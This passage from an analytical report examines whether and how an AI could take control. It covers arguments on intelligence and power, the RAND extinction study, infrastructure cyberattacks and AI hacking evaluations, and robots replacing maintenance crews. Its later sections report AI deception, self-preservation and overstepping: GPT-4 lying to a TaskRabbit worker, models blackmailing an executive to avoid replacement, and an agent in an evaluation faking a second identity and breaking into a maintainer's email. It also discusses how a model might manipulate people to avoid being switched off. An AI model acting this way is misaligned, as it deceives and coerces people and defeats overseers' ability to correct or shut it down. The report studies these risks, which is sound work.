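AI Impacts isn't convinced by this. Chief executives may need charm as well as intelligence, and if few people have a lot of both, companies will sometimes pick the charming candidate over the cleverer one, which would produce the same data. The data also describe who gets each job, not how well they do it. AI Impacts accepts that extra intelligence may bring smaller benefits over long periods but thinks it unlikely that people with AI tools could really compete with a superintelligence, since people are bad at many things that are perfectly predictable.

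The chief executive also has to be able to trust the advisers, which is difficult if the AI has aims that its operators don't share. If the advisers are copies of the AI that the company is trying to compete with, they may all give slightly bad advice, and it could be years before anyone notices. The defence works much better with narrow tools whose answers someone can check. The meaning of "short-term" has also changed since 2022, when AI could do tasks that took people minutes. By late 2026, agents were finishing software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. That is still far short of a chief executive's plans, which cover years.

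### Power on loan

Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, argues in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022) that people get most of their power from society and rather little from their own intelligence. A person twice as clever as everyone else, for example, doesn't get a phone that is twice as good. Grace compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average person in present-day America. Alice may struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the ocean. If human-level intelligence by itself gets you only what Alice has, intelligence somewhat above that level shouldn't get an AI much more.

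Cegłowski had made the same objection using the television comedy *Gilligan's Island*, whose castaways include a brilliant professor but can't build a boat. He guessed that Intel's best chip designers, stranded on an island, would need centuries to make microchips again. Grace's larger example is the Manhattan Project, which took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with the mathematician John von Neumann among them.

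MIRI answered the castaway example by arguing that an AI could be many geniuses rather than one. A rack of servers could hold several villages of Einsteins, and whatever one learned, the others would soon know. Grace accepts much of this. She expects AIs to be better than people at absorbing recorded knowledge and at working together, so her argument applies mainly to a small number of AIs only moderately smarter than we are. It is weaker against hundreds of millions of copies, which are more like a society than a person, but even they would need access to other people's laboratories and factories.

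What you can do in a society depends on your job, your legal rights and who listens to you, and Grace points out that people may decide not to give an AI much of this access. If an AI earns money, its owner may keep all of it. People might also prefer not to hire an AI whose aims they can't check, even if it is very good at the work. In 2022 she could still describe a future in which most customers wanted programs that turn one thing into another, as an image generator does, and few wanted AIs that pursue goals. Demand for agents has since been strong.

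The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the fullest case for relying on institutions in 2025, in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They describe AI as a tool that, like electricity or the internet, can transform society without resembling a new species. They argue that people can and should stay in control of it, and that this takes neither drastic policies nor technical breakthroughs. They separate intelligence from power, meaning the ability to change one's surroundings. A developer may not be able to limit how intelligent AI becomes, but its users can limit its permissions, keep records of what it does and have other systems ready to stop it. Banks limit employees in a similar way, so that even a very clever cashier can't open the vault alone.

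They also predicted that AI wouldn't do meaningfully better than trained people at getting others to act against their own interests, especially if the trained people worked in teams with simple software. They made the same prediction about forecasting events such as elections. They objected that people in existing persuasion tests usually lose little or nothing by changing their minds. Someone who agrees with a chatbot about a tax they never think about may still refuse to send it their savings.

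The prediction is only about persuading people to act against their interests. AI has since beaten skilled people in some persuasion experiments, but those results don't refute the prediction, because agreeing with a stranger or giving to charity isn't obviously against anyone's interests. Even if the prediction is correct, a gatekeeper could still be at risk, because someone who connects an AI to speed up work on a vaccine thinks this is in everybody's interest.

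The larger argument depends on what institutions do. Narayanan and Kapoor call their view a description, a prediction and a prescription. The prescription is hard to fault, and it overlaps with the advice to limit an AI's affordances and permissions. But the prediction holds only if thousands of companies keep refusing to give AI access that would save them money. Banks restrict their cashiers because they have centuries of experience with theft and because regulators insist on it, whereas companies have had AI agents for only a few years. An AI could also get access without being granted it, by stealing a password or by acting through a person who is authorized to sign.

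### Extinction, and something short of it

A study that RAND published in 2025 brings all of these objections together. Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon tried to work out how an AI could kill every human being, leaving aside whether it would want to. Vermeer wrote in Scientific American that the team started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and spread out.

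They looked at nuclear war, engineered disease and climate change. They concluded that nuclear war would be cataclysmic but would probably leave survivors. They couldn't rule out extinction by engineered disease or climate change, but they thought either would be immensely difficult to bring about and couldn't happen by accident. The hypothesis therefore did only moderately well. The word "conclusively" also makes it rather hard to disprove, because almost any scenario about the future is partly uncertain.

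The most useful part of the study may be a piece of arithmetic. Suppose a disease killed 99.99 per cent of people. With a world population of about 8.2 billion, the number left alive would be

$$8{,}200{,}000{,}000 \times 0.0001 = 820{,}000.$$

Vermeer says that a few thousand survivors could eventually revive the species, so an event could be by far the worst in history and still fall well short of extinction. The last few thousand would also be the hardest to reach, since they would include people on remote islands and anyone who had isolated themselves when they heard the news.

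The team found that an AI would need four things, and concluded that it would fail if it lacked any of them:

- the aim of causing extinction
- control of the key physical systems, such as weapons or chemical plants
- the ability to persuade people to help it, and to hide what it is doing for long enough
- the ability to keep going without people to maintain it

Both of the AI's routes are on this list, and the study treats both as necessary. If an AI controlled machinery but couldn't persuade or deceive anybody, people would soon notice it, while they could still cut its power. An AI that could charm everyone but controlled no machinery would depend on helpers to do the killing, and most of them would stop when they saw what their work was for. The two routes overlap in practice, however, since an AI that persuades the manager of a chemical plant to do whatever it suggests more or less controls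 the plant.

The Existential Risk Observatory, an Amsterdam-based organisation that campaigns about such dangers, replied that RAND's study was wrong to use extinction as its threshold. People can permanently lose control without dying out, it argued, and it takes much less to bring that about. Its example was the German bombing of Rotterdam in May 1940, which killed about 1,150 of the Netherlands' nine million or so inhabitants, roughly one in 8,000. The country then surrendered. The Observatory added that an AI in control could take centuries to wipe people out if it wanted to, using whatever means it liked. It also objected that RAND had considered only three threats, when a superintelligence might think of others.

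The reply is right about the bar, but Rotterdam is an imperfect example. The Dutch surrendered to an army that was already in the country and could occupy every town. An AI would need an equivalent of that army, which brings back the problem of physical control. The occupation also ended after five years, because other countries' armies drove the Germans out. Control by an AI would be permanent only if nobody outside its reach was strong enough to end it.

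Even so, the list of requirements is shorter for taking control than for killing everyone. The AI doesn't need to want anyone dead, and it doesn't have to survive without people, because they can go on maintaining it. Surviving without people is the requirement an AI is furthest from meeting in 2026, when human crews still run the power stations and replace broken parts. This dependence on people would protect them from an AI that wanted to kill everyone tomorrow, but not from one that kept the crews working under its orders.

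## Control of infrastructure through software (2010 to 2026)

Software can move something in the physical world only if somebody has connected a computer to a motor, valve or switch. In a waterworks or a power station, that computer is often a programmable logic controller, a small, rugged machine that reads sensors and starts pumps or opens valves in response. Someone who takes over a controller can do whatever the controller can do, so they can stop a pump but can't install a new one. Engineers also add safety devices that software can't override, such as a fuse that melts when the current is too high.

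Even so, much infrastructure is connected, and human hackers have attacked it often enough to give some idea of what is possible. A superintelligence could presumably do better.

### What human hackers have managed

Stuxnet, malicious software that security researchers discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges at Natanz, Iran's main plant for enriching uranium. It changed how fast they spun while the operators' screens showed normal readings, so the operators had no reason to intervene. Iran replaced about 1,000 of its roughly 9,000 centrifuges in late 2009 and early 2010, and Stuxnet is the most likely reason. The plant's control systems were not connected to outside networks, so somebody must have carried the software in, knowingly or not.

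Stuxnet took years to prepare. According to the New York Times, the United States and Israel began the project in 2006 and tested the software on centrifuges of the type Iran used. Stuxnet infected about 100,000 computers around the world, but nearly all of these infections caused no physical damage because its makers had written it for one particular arrangement of machinery. Iran installed new centrifuges and continued enriching uranium.

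In December 2015, hackers switched off dozens of substations belonging to three Ukrainian electricity companies, which cut off about 225,000 customers. They had been inside the companies' networks for at least six months. Crews drove to the substations and restored power to all the customers by hand within about six hours. The computers took much longer to recover, and Kim Zetter reported in Wired more than two months later that the control centres were still not fully working. Zetter warned that many American utilities lack the manual controls that made the quick recovery possible.

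A year later, hackers cut the power at a transmission substation near Kyiv, using software that could operate the switches automatically. The city lost about a fifth of its supply for roughly an hour, until engineers again restored it by hand. Joe Slowik of the security company Dragos later argued that the hackers had meant to do lasting damage to equipment but failed because part of their software didn't work. The United States has blamed both attacks on Russian military intelligence, which is well funded and skilled.

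In May 2021, a ransomware attack led to the shutdown of the Colonial Pipeline, which carries about 45 per cent of the fuel used on the US East Coast. After about a week of preparation, the criminals used a stolen password to get into the company's office network, locked its files and demanded a ransom. They don't seem to have reached the computers that run the pipeline, but the company couldn't be sure how far they had got, so it shut the pipeline down within about an hour of finding the ransom note. It paid a ransom of about $4.4 million but relied largely on its own backups to recover. Fuel began to move again after five days, by which time panic buying had emptied thousands of petrol stations.

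Colonial's decision bears on the argument in *Takeover Not Required* that people won't switch off something they depend on. On a suspicion, the company shut down a pipeline that supplied almost half of the East Coast's fuel. But it expected to restart the pipeline within days and had no reason to think the pipeline would resist being shut down.

The most widespread disruption of this period was an accident. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update, and about 8.5 million Windows computers crashed. Microsoft estimated that this was less than 1 per cent of all Windows computers, but CrowdStrike's customers included many airlines, hospitals and banks. Delta Air Lines alone cancelled about 7,000 flights.

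CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. That didn't help most of the computers that had already crashed, because they couldn't stay on for long enough to receive a correction, and somebody had to repair many of them in person. If each had taken a technician 15 minutes, the whole job would have come to

$$8{,}500{,}000 \times 0.25 \approx 2.1\ \text{million hours},$$

or about a thousand years of full-time work for one person. A great many technicians shared it, and CrowdStrike's chief executive said that about 97 per cent of the affected systems were running again within a week. An AI that controlled the updates of a supplier like this could do at least as much harm, and unlike CrowdStrike it wouldn't help with the repairs.

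### Breaking a system and running it

Apart from Stuxnet, these cases all involved stopping something, which is much easier than making it work for you. One fault can stop a power station, but keeping it going for a month takes fuel deliveries, repairs and constant small adjustments. An attacker who wants a blackout can leave as soon as the lights go out, but one who wants the electricity has to stay in control. Once the owners notice, they can disconnect the computers and operate the switches by hand, as the Ukrainians did. Stuxnet interfered with the plant's machinery for months, but only because the Iranians kept the plant running and didn't know they had lost full control of it.

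Hijacking other people's computers is easier than controlling infrastructure. Criminals have run networks of hijacked computers for years, using them to send spam or mine cryptocurrency while the owners unknowingly pay for the electricity and repairs. An AI needs computers more than it needs a power station, so hijacking them could give it much of what it needs without control of any infrastructure. People disagree about whether anyone could then remove it from the internet.

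Extortion is another way to profit from a system that an attacker can break but not operate. The Colonial criminals couldn't run the pipeline, but the company paid them to undo the attack. The US Justice Department later recovered most of the bitcoin. An AI that could black out a city might similarly demand that the city's engineers work for it. Hacking alone wouldn't be enough, because the engineers would also have to believe the threat and decide to give in.

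### What AI has added

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that hackers, whom it believed to be working for the Chinese state, had used its model Claude to try to spy on about thirty organisations and had broken into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, with people making perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign. *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), a report by Booz Allen, a consultancy that sells cyber security, describes this as the first large-scale espionage campaign conducted almost entirely by AI.

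People had still chosen the targets, and they had deceived Claude by telling it the work was legitimate security testing. Claude also made things up, for example by reporting passwords that didn't work. The campaign aimed to steal information, so it gives little evidence about controlling machinery.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, builds simulated networks for AI models to attack. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* describes a corporate network that takes 32 steps to compromise and an industrial control system, called Cooling Tower, that takes seven. When AISI first tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, the model couldn't complete Cooling Tower, though AISI cautioned that this didn't necessarily show that the model was bad at attacking industrial systems. In May 2026, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*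 reported that a newer version of the same model had completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts, the first time any model had done so.

Both of those networks were small and undefended, and the models started with access that an attacker would normally have to gain first. AISI's next network, Zero Energy, was considerably harder. It imitates a company doing sensitive commercial research, with many of the protections a careful company would use but no industrial machinery. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra gained the control the test required in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median run for GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

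AISI attached several caveats to this result. The models ran without their safeguards, and a mistake in setting up the network gave them a better starting position than AISI had intended. Some of Windows' built-in protections were off, and the network had automated defences but no one monitoring it. The lack of human monitoring may matter most, since an alert team might well notice something in 15 hours, which is longer than a night shift. But AISI also thought that a bigger budget or better supporting software could improve the models' results.

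The tests closest to real machinery took place in Booz Allen's isolated industrial laboratory. In *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes*, Townsend (2026) reports that AI models met every objective in eight scenarios there and moved physical equipment. The models went from the outer edge of the system to an industrial control network in just over 16 minutes. The hackers in Ukraine needed months, but they were attacking three working electricity companies and had to avoid being noticed.

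AI models still differ a lot in how well they do this kind of work. The security company Frenos gave ten of them information about industrial targets and asked them to plan attacks, without carrying any out. Sabin (2026), in *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems*, reports that three models produced a successful plan in roughly 90 per cent of attempts. Three others that Frenos also considered frontier models succeeded in only 18 to 32 per cent. Frenos didn't name the models, so outsiders can't tell whether the best were simply the newest.

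Sabin also points out that industrial systems can react badly to unexpected commands, so even a failed attack might disrupt them. This helps an AI trying to cause damage, but it is a problem for one trying to take over a power station and keep it running. If that AI learned by trial and error, it might break the station before learning to operate it.

### The summer of 2026

Hackers have begun to use AI against real utilities. In July 2026 they targeted more than a hundred American water systems, according to TechRadar's *CISA says over 100 US water systems were targeted in July 2026*, which cites figures from the US government's cyber security agency. Their identity is uncertain, though reports point to an Iranian group. In August, American agencies warned that attackers were using AI-generated scripts against a common type of industrial controller (Greig, 2026, *NSA, FBI warns of hackers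 using AI-generated tools in attacks*).

These hackers were people using AI tools, not an AI acting for itself. Security specialists quoted in *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack* (Sabin, 2026) thought that AI had reduced the time and expertise hackers needed to understand the equipment, but hadn't fundamentally changed how they get into such systems. In the past, hackers might have had to buy a controller or study its manuals before attacking one.

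The effects were fairly small. Water pressure changed in some towns, and officials told residents to boil their water as a precaution. Lyngaas (2026) reported in *Sweeping cyberattack on water systems in multiple states has officials on edge* that some utilities took their systems offline and switched to manual operation. Alpena Township in Michigan lost remote monitoring of its water and sewers on 27 July. Both services kept running until the township got its monitoring back, according to DysruptionHub's *Alpena Township, Michigan, restores water and sewer monitoring after cyberattack*.

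That same month, a cyberattack stopped a small British generator for four days. The Irish Times' *Iran-linked hackers accused of cyberattack that shut down British power plant* (2026) reported the suspected link to Iran, but it isn't clear that the hackers used AI. TechRadar's *How did Iran manage to knock a UK power generator offline* quoted a British government statement that the wider energy system was never at risk.

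Four days is much shorter than the recovery time in POWER Magazine's *Minutes to Exploit—Months to Recover* (2026), an article by the equipment maker Siemens Energy. The article gives 15 minutes as the time AI may need to exploit a weakness and months as the time utilities take to recover. Siemens Energy has a commercial interest in this claim, but months may still be the right figure for restoring computers. In Ukraine, power returned within hours although the control centres took months to recover, because people could do the computers' job in the meantime.

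### Staff, parts and fuel

The crews who can run a waterworks by hand also maintain it the rest of the time. RAND's study of extinction listed four requirements for an AI to cause it, including the ability to keep operating without human maintainers. That requirement is harder to meet than the computer side of the problem might suggest.

Control rooms need few people. In the spring of 2020, New York's grid operator protected itself against Covid by having a few dozen control-room staff live at work for weeks. An AI could probably do much of their work, which is mostly reading screens and giving instructions. But outside the control room, people climb pylons, cut back trees, clean filters and replace burnt-out parts. Operators usually refuel a nuclear reactor every 18 to 24 months. Gas-fired stations need a constant supply of fuel and seldom store much on site, so a stopped compressor far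 away can shut one down.

Spare parts are sometimes even harder to get than staff. A large power transformer, which changes the voltage so that electricity can travel long distances, can weigh several hundred tonnes, and manufacturers often build each one to order. In 2025 the consultancy Wood Mackenzie put the average wait for a power transformer at 128 weeks, or about two and a half years. Destroying many of them could cause a very long blackout. An AI that relied on the grid would face the same wait for each replacement and would also need a factory, a heavy-haulage crew and a crane.

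Data centres wear out too, though perhaps more slowly than people expect. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta reported on 54 days of training an AI on 16,384 graphics chips. Something interrupted the work unexpectedly 419 times, or about once every three hours, and faults in the chips or their memory caused 220 of those interruptions. At that rate, about 9 per cent of the chips would develop a fault each year. If every fault were permanent and nobody replaced anything, half of the chips would still be working after

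$$\frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln 0.91} \approx 7\ \text{years}.$$

An abandoned data centre would probably stop because its cooling or power supply failed, long before it ran out of working chips. Backup generators usually have enough diesel for a few days at most, and somebody has to deliver more. An AI could last longer beside a hydroelectric dam or a solar farm with batteries, where no one has to bring fuel, but it would still depend on pumps and electrical equipment that eventually fail.

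Making new chips is harder still. The Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the machines that print the finest patterns on advanced chips. Each machine has about 100,000 parts and fills some 40 shipping containers, and ASML keeps engineers near its customers' factories to maintain the machines. An AI that took over a chip plant's software would still need ASML and its suppliers to keep making spare parts.

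### Robots in place of crews

An AI might eventually use robots for all this. Suppose a humanoid robot picks and packs car parts on a production line and succeeds 96 per cent of the time. At one attempt a minute, it would fail about 19 times in an eight-hour shift, and a person would presumably have to sort out at least some of those failures.

Picking and packing is also much more predictable than repair. The parts arrive in a known place, and the robot does nearly the same thing each time. A crew sent to fix a broken pump may find a seized bolt, a flooded floor and a drawing that doesn't match what the last crew installed.

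Researchers already use general-purpose language models to plan what robots do, which suggests that an AI may not need a separate control system for every job. It could also practise in simulation, where it can start again after a mistake. But a real robot that drops a spanner across a live terminal during a repair may cause a second breakdown.

The number of robots matters as well as their skill. American utilities employ nearly 600,000 people. If one robot could work round the clock and replace three of them, replacing them all would take about 200,000 robots. The research firm Omdia estimated that manufacturers shipped about 13,000 humanoids worldwide in 2025. At that rate, making 200,000 would take about 15 years, even if every robot went to American utilities and none broke. Production is growing quickly, so it would probably take far less time, but people still run the factories that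 build the robots.

Millions of robots of other kinds already exist. Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025) warned in the RAND paper *Averting a Robot Catastrophe* that a single software update might be enough to give an adversary control of them. The paper mainly considers hostile states and criminals, but it includes an AI acting for itself. In its worst case, driverless vehicles and drones carry explosives to the fuel tanks around the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach, while other vehicles block the roads to keep emergency services out.

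CrowdStrike's accident makes the update part of this believable, since one company's mistake reached 8.5 million computers within 78 minutes. Hijacking robots would be harder than crashing computers, because the robots would have to keep working and carry out a plan. They also come from different makers, so one update wouldn't reach them all. The figure of millions includes many drones, vehicles and warehouse machines, which could do terrible damage but couldn't repair a transformer, so for now an AI that seized these robots would be much better equipped to break infrastructure than to run it.

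More capable robots would change this, and Vermeer and colleagues were most concerned about machines that combine mobility, dexterous hands and powerful onboard computers. The same features would also make a robot useful for repairs. The researchers suggested designing robots for particular jobs where possible and banning the most dangerous combinations of abilities, but they admitted that such limits could cost a country business.

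The paper also warns that if robots take over repair work, trained people may be in short supply when the robots fail or turn hostile. Ukraine recovered quickly because crews knew how to operate the substations by hand, and the American water utilities could switch to manual operation in 2026 for the same reason. A utility that replaced its crews with robots might save money in normal years but have no trained people to send in an emergency.

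### How far an AI could get without people

On this evidence, an AI good at hacking could cause local blackouts, interrupt water supplies and, if it got into the right software supplier, stop a large part of the world's office computers for several days. A superintelligence might do all of these at once and keep attacking during the repairs, which no human group has managed. Such attacks could kill a lot of people, especially if they destroyed equipment that takes years to replace. They would also damage the electricity supply and data centres that the AI itself needed.

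As long as crews can reach the switches, an AI that has taken over a power station can keep it running for its own purposes only if they don't notice, don't mind or are too frightened to object. To do without the crews, it would need robots that could handle unfamiliar repairs, including repairs to other robots, and enough of them to look after fuel supplies and parts factories as well as power stations. Better software alone wouldn't provide these robots, although it could speed up their design and lead more companies to buy them.

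One sign of progress would be a power station that ran for several years, through at least one serious breakdown, without anyone visiting it. Many small hydroelectric plants and wind farms already have no permanent staff, but a crew still has to come when something breaks. Until robots can replace that crew, an AI that needs electricity will depend on people to keep producing it. People have good reason to do so anyway because they need the electricity too, and an AI that avoided attention could use some of it without giving them orders.

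## People who acted for a machine (2022 to 2026)

In May 2023 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind current AI, left Google and began warning about the technology. He told a conference that week that AI systems much smarter than people would be very good at manipulating people, and that even if such systems couldn't pull levers directly, "they can certainly get us to pull levers". Brown reports in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI* that Hinton also expected an AI to keep people around for a while to run the power stations.

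Hinton's example was that a good manipulator can "invade a building in Washington" without going there, presumably a reference to the attack on the Capitol in January 2021. An AI trying to get its containment lifted would have a harder task in one respect. It would have to persuade one of the few people able to lift it, while someone raising a crowd can use almost any few thousand people out of many millions.

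Hinton has since applied the argument to the off switch. He predicted that AI would manipulate people to avoid being switched off, as Hogg (2023) reported in *Rogue AI will learn to 'manipulate people'*. In September 2026 he told CNN that a kill switch wouldn't work in the long run, according to The News International's *Godfather of AI says kill switch won't save us from AI* (2026). That week a US senator had tried to rush through a bill requiring such switches, and another senator had blocked it.

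He gave his reasons in an interview with the American television programme *Firing Line*. 观察者网 published a Chinese translation that November in *中国对AI的理解，比美国政府要深入得多* (2026). He said that current systems are already about as persuasive as people and that a superintelligence would be far more persuasive, so it could talk the person in charge of the switch out of pressing it.

This assumes that the person who controls the off switch reads the AI's messages. Someone who never reads them can't be persuaded directly, but will probably rely on colleagues who do. The switch could also be automatic. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in September that his company was developing automatic shut-offs. An AI would then have to persuade whoever can adjust or disable them, and tripwires have the same weakness.

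No superintelligence exists to test this on, but since 2022 some people have acted for much weaker systems, or because of them.

### An engineer and a hired stranger

Blake Lemoine was a Google engineer whose job included testing LaMDA, an unreleased chatbot, for hateful language. He came to believe it was sentient. In the spring of 2022 he took his case to Google's executives, who dismissed it, and then to the Washington Post. He also brought in a lawyer because, he told Wired, LaMDA had asked for one. Google suspended him in June for breaking its confidentiality rules and fired him in July.

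Lemoine acted out of sympathy. LaMDA had written that it was afraid of being turned off and that this would be like death, and he thought it was a person with rights. LaMDA's requests for his help are weak evidence that it had an aim, because Lemoine had often suggested the idea himself. In the conversation he published, he told LaMDA he was assuming that it wanted more people at Google to know it was sentient, and it agreed. LaMDA also played roles on request. A year earlier, Google had demonstrated it by having it answer questions as Pluto, so it would probably have played a frightened prisoner too.

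Still, Lemoine risked his career, and nobody had to design a plan to make him do it. He achieved very little for LaMDA, which stayed on Google's computers under the control of people who didn't share his view.

The best-known case of an AI deceiving someone to get help comes from OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* (2023). Testers at the non-profit Alignment Research Center wanted to know whether GPT-4 could gather resources and copy itself. GPT-4 had to get past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep programs out. It asked for help from a worker on TaskRabbit, the odd-jobs website that MIRI had suggested an AI could use. The worker asked, half joking, whether the customer was a robot. GPT-4 said it wasn't and claimed that poor eyesight made the images hard to see. The worker then provided the answer.

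GPT-4 had human help, which retellings of this story often leave out. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell went through the testers' fuller notes and found that a tester had suggested TaskRabbit. GPT-4 couldn't use a web browser, so the tester also operated the site for it. But GPT-4 seems to have come up with the lie itself. When the testers asked it to reason out loud, it wrote that it should not reveal that it was a robot and should make up an excuse.

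The worker was doing a paid job and had been given a believable reason for it. GPT-4 sought the help to complete a task its testers had set. The manipulation was modest, because solving CAPTCHAs for strangers is an established trade. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) cites prices as low as $1 per thousand CAPTCHAs, and those buyers don't have to give an excuse. The worker did ask whether the client was a robot, but a one-line claim of bad eyesight was enough to settle the question.

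### The users who wanted GPT-4o back

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed its older models from ChatGPT, including GPT-4o. Many users were furious. Some had built their work around GPT-4o or liked how it wrote. Others described it as a friend or a partner and said they were grieving. Within about a day Altman promised to restore GPT-4o for paying subscribers, and OpenAI did so.

In effect, OpenAI had switched an AI off, and its users got it switched on again. They couldn't switch it on themselves, so they used their subscriptions and social media accounts to put pressure on the people who could.

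There is no good evidence that GPT-4o sought any of this. OpenAI had trained it partly on what users liked, and in April 2025 withdrew one update because it flattered people too much. An AI that pleases people will tend to acquire defenders, whether or not it wants them. In one way this makes the case more worrying, because an AI that did want defenders could learn from it how to win them.

In January 2026 OpenAI tried again to retire GPT-4o. It announced that it would remove the model from ChatGPT on 13 February, and said that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose it on a given day, which was probably still hundreds of thousands of people. Users protested and signed petitions again, but OpenAI went ahead. By then it had given notice, most users had moved to newer models, and the company had less to lose by annoying the rest. The 2025 campaign had worked on a business that wanted to keep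 its customers, so it is weak evidence of whether the same pressure would work on people who thought the AI was dangerous.

### Agents as employers

Paying people is simpler than winning their sympathy. RentAHuman, a website where AI agents can hire people for physical jobs, opened on 1 February 2026. According to Built In's *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’*, its founders had built it in a day and a half, and 130 people had applied for work by the next morning. Semafor reports that one agent helping to run a convention noticed that the beer was running low and paid somebody to deliver more. The start-up investor Y Combinator, which backs the site, lists an AI-managed laundromat among its experiments.

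It is unclear how much of the hiring AIs do themselves. Mehta and Deshkumar collected the 303 listings that were public on 20 February. Customers had posted 99 of them through channels meant for software, but a person can also write a script that posts advertisements. They found only suggestive signs of agents acting by themselves, such as an urgent delivery request from an account called Clawdia. By 31 May, the share of customers openly identified as AIs was still small. YeckehZaare (2026), in *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, examined 779 listings for actual tasks and found that 72 were labelled as coming from an agent or bot. Those 72 came from 20 account names, and two rival sites had almost no listings.

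Workers were plentiful, but demand for them was weaker. The February listings offered 12,049 places at a median price of $25 per worker and drew 50,953 applications. Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026) describes a reporter who earned nothing in two days on the site. Customers had already cancelled more than half of the 779 listings in the May audit.

The workers also had little idea who they were working for. In February the site labelled nearly every customer "human", including all 99 who had used the software channels. In May, 31 per cent of the listings included a request for proof of the worker's identity, so a worker might have had to identify themselves to software.

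Mehta and Deshkumar found some worrying listings that asked people to open accounts for others, stand in for someone else or help get past a login check. The site had no rules to screen for such jobs. They wrote seven simple ones, which flagged 52 of the 303 listings with only one false alarm.

Yudkowsky's early takeover scenario needed couriers and laboratories that would fill an order without asking why, and RentAHuman makes couriers cheap to hire. It is much less useful to an AI that needs a data centre's night engineer, because that engineer probably isn't looking for jobs that pay $25 each.

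Personal agents can give an AI a familiar name, which a hired stranger can't. CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (October 2026) reports that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts for Muse, Meta's agent, within a month and a half. OpenAI's competing agents, called Dots, can send email and make purchases through whatever accounts their users connect, according to Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (December 2026). Users act for the machine by handing over access in advance. They do so because it saves them time, and the request comes from a company selling a product.

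These agents work for their users, and nothing suggests that they have plans of their own. If one did, its messages would come from the address of someone the recipient knows, such as a sister or boss, so the recipient would have much less reason than the TaskRabbit worker to ask whether a robot had written them.

### Threats and false friends

An AI could also frighten people into helping. Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch and colleagues, 2025) tested whether 16 models from several developers would try this in an invented company. In the main experiment, the model managed the company's email and had instructions to promote American competitiveness. It learned from the messages that an executive called Kyle was having an affair and planned to replace it at five o'clock that afternoon with a model that had a different goal.

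Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash threatened to expose him in 96 per cent of runs. GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta did so in 80 per cent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 per cent. Nobody had told the models to do it. In one test, instructions that forbade using personal information as leverage cut the blackmail rate to 37 per cent.

The researchers had designed the story to make blackmail the obvious move. They blocked the gentler options and revealed the affair in a small set of emails in which nearly every detail mattered to the plot. A model trained on many thrillers might simply continue this one. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed Kyle in 55 per cent of the runs in which it wrote that the situation seemed real, and in 6.5 per cent of those in which it wrote that it was probably in a test. People can read this as reassuring, because the model rarely resorted to blackmail when it suspected a test, or as worrying,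 because it did so far more often when it took the situation to be real. The researchers knew of no such blackmail outside tests. The models they tested are now old, so the rates don't describe current ones.

Kyle was fictional, so the experiment can't show whether the threats would have worked. Blackmail could also backfire on an AI trying to avoid shutdown. A real Kyle could confess to his wife and forward the email to the board, which would then have a strong reason to shut the AI down before five o'clock.

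A case from 2026 did involve real people. *‘Sock puppets’* (Field, 2026) reports a lecture in which Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, described it. During an evaluation by the UK's AI Security Institute, an agent running on Claude posted malicious code on GitHub, a website where programmers share their work. A human maintainer was blocking the agent. The agent hid the evidence of what it had done and created a second identity, which posed as a user of the software and argued that the agent's request was reasonable. The agent also broke into the maintainer's email.

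In this case the AI clearly sought a person's cooperation, and as far as Christiano's account shows, nobody had suggested the false persona. Like GPT-4, it was working on a challenge its testers had set, but it invented an ally rather than just giving a single excuse. It also used both persuasion and hacking, so the maintainer could have refused every request and still lost control of the mailbox.

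### Emails that people click on

Phishing, which means tricking people with messages that appear to come from someone trustworthy, can be tested against a control group, unlike these cases. Fred Heiding, Simon Lermen and colleagues did this in 2024 with 101 volunteers. An AI looked people up online and wrote them emails without human help, and 54 per cent of those who received one clicked on the link. Emails written by human experts also got 54 per cent, those written by an AI with some human editing got 56 per cent, and ordinary junk email got 12 per cent. With only about 25 people in each group, any of these figures could be off by 20 points, but the gap between the personal messages and the junk is too big to be luck.

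Rates were lower in later trials. In 2025 Heiding and Reuters tested chatbot-written scam emails on 108 older volunteers, and about 11 per cent clicked. Hoxhunt, which sells training against phishing, compared AI agents with its own specialists on a much larger number of employees. In March 2025, 2.8 per cent of the employees fell for the AI's emails and 2.3 per cent fell for the specialists'. Two years earlier the specialists had done much better than the AI.

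A click rate therefore depends heavily on who receives the message and how much the writer knows about them. Clicking a link is also a minor act that people perform dozens of times a day, and a gatekeeper who would click a link in a parcel notice might be unwilling to connect a server to the internet. In these trials, the AI sought clicks only because researchers had told it to.

### One person in a hundred, or three out of three

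Even low rates become important when an AI can approach a lot of people. If each of *n* people yields with probability *p*, and they decide independently, the chance that at least one yields is

$$1 - (1 - p)^n.$$

With *p* at 1 per cent and 100 people, this comes to 63 per cent, by the same calculation as for the 100 ways out of containment. Lemoine's case looks rather like this. Google said that hundreds of its researchers and engineers had talked to LaMDA and that it knew of nobody else who had reacted as he did.

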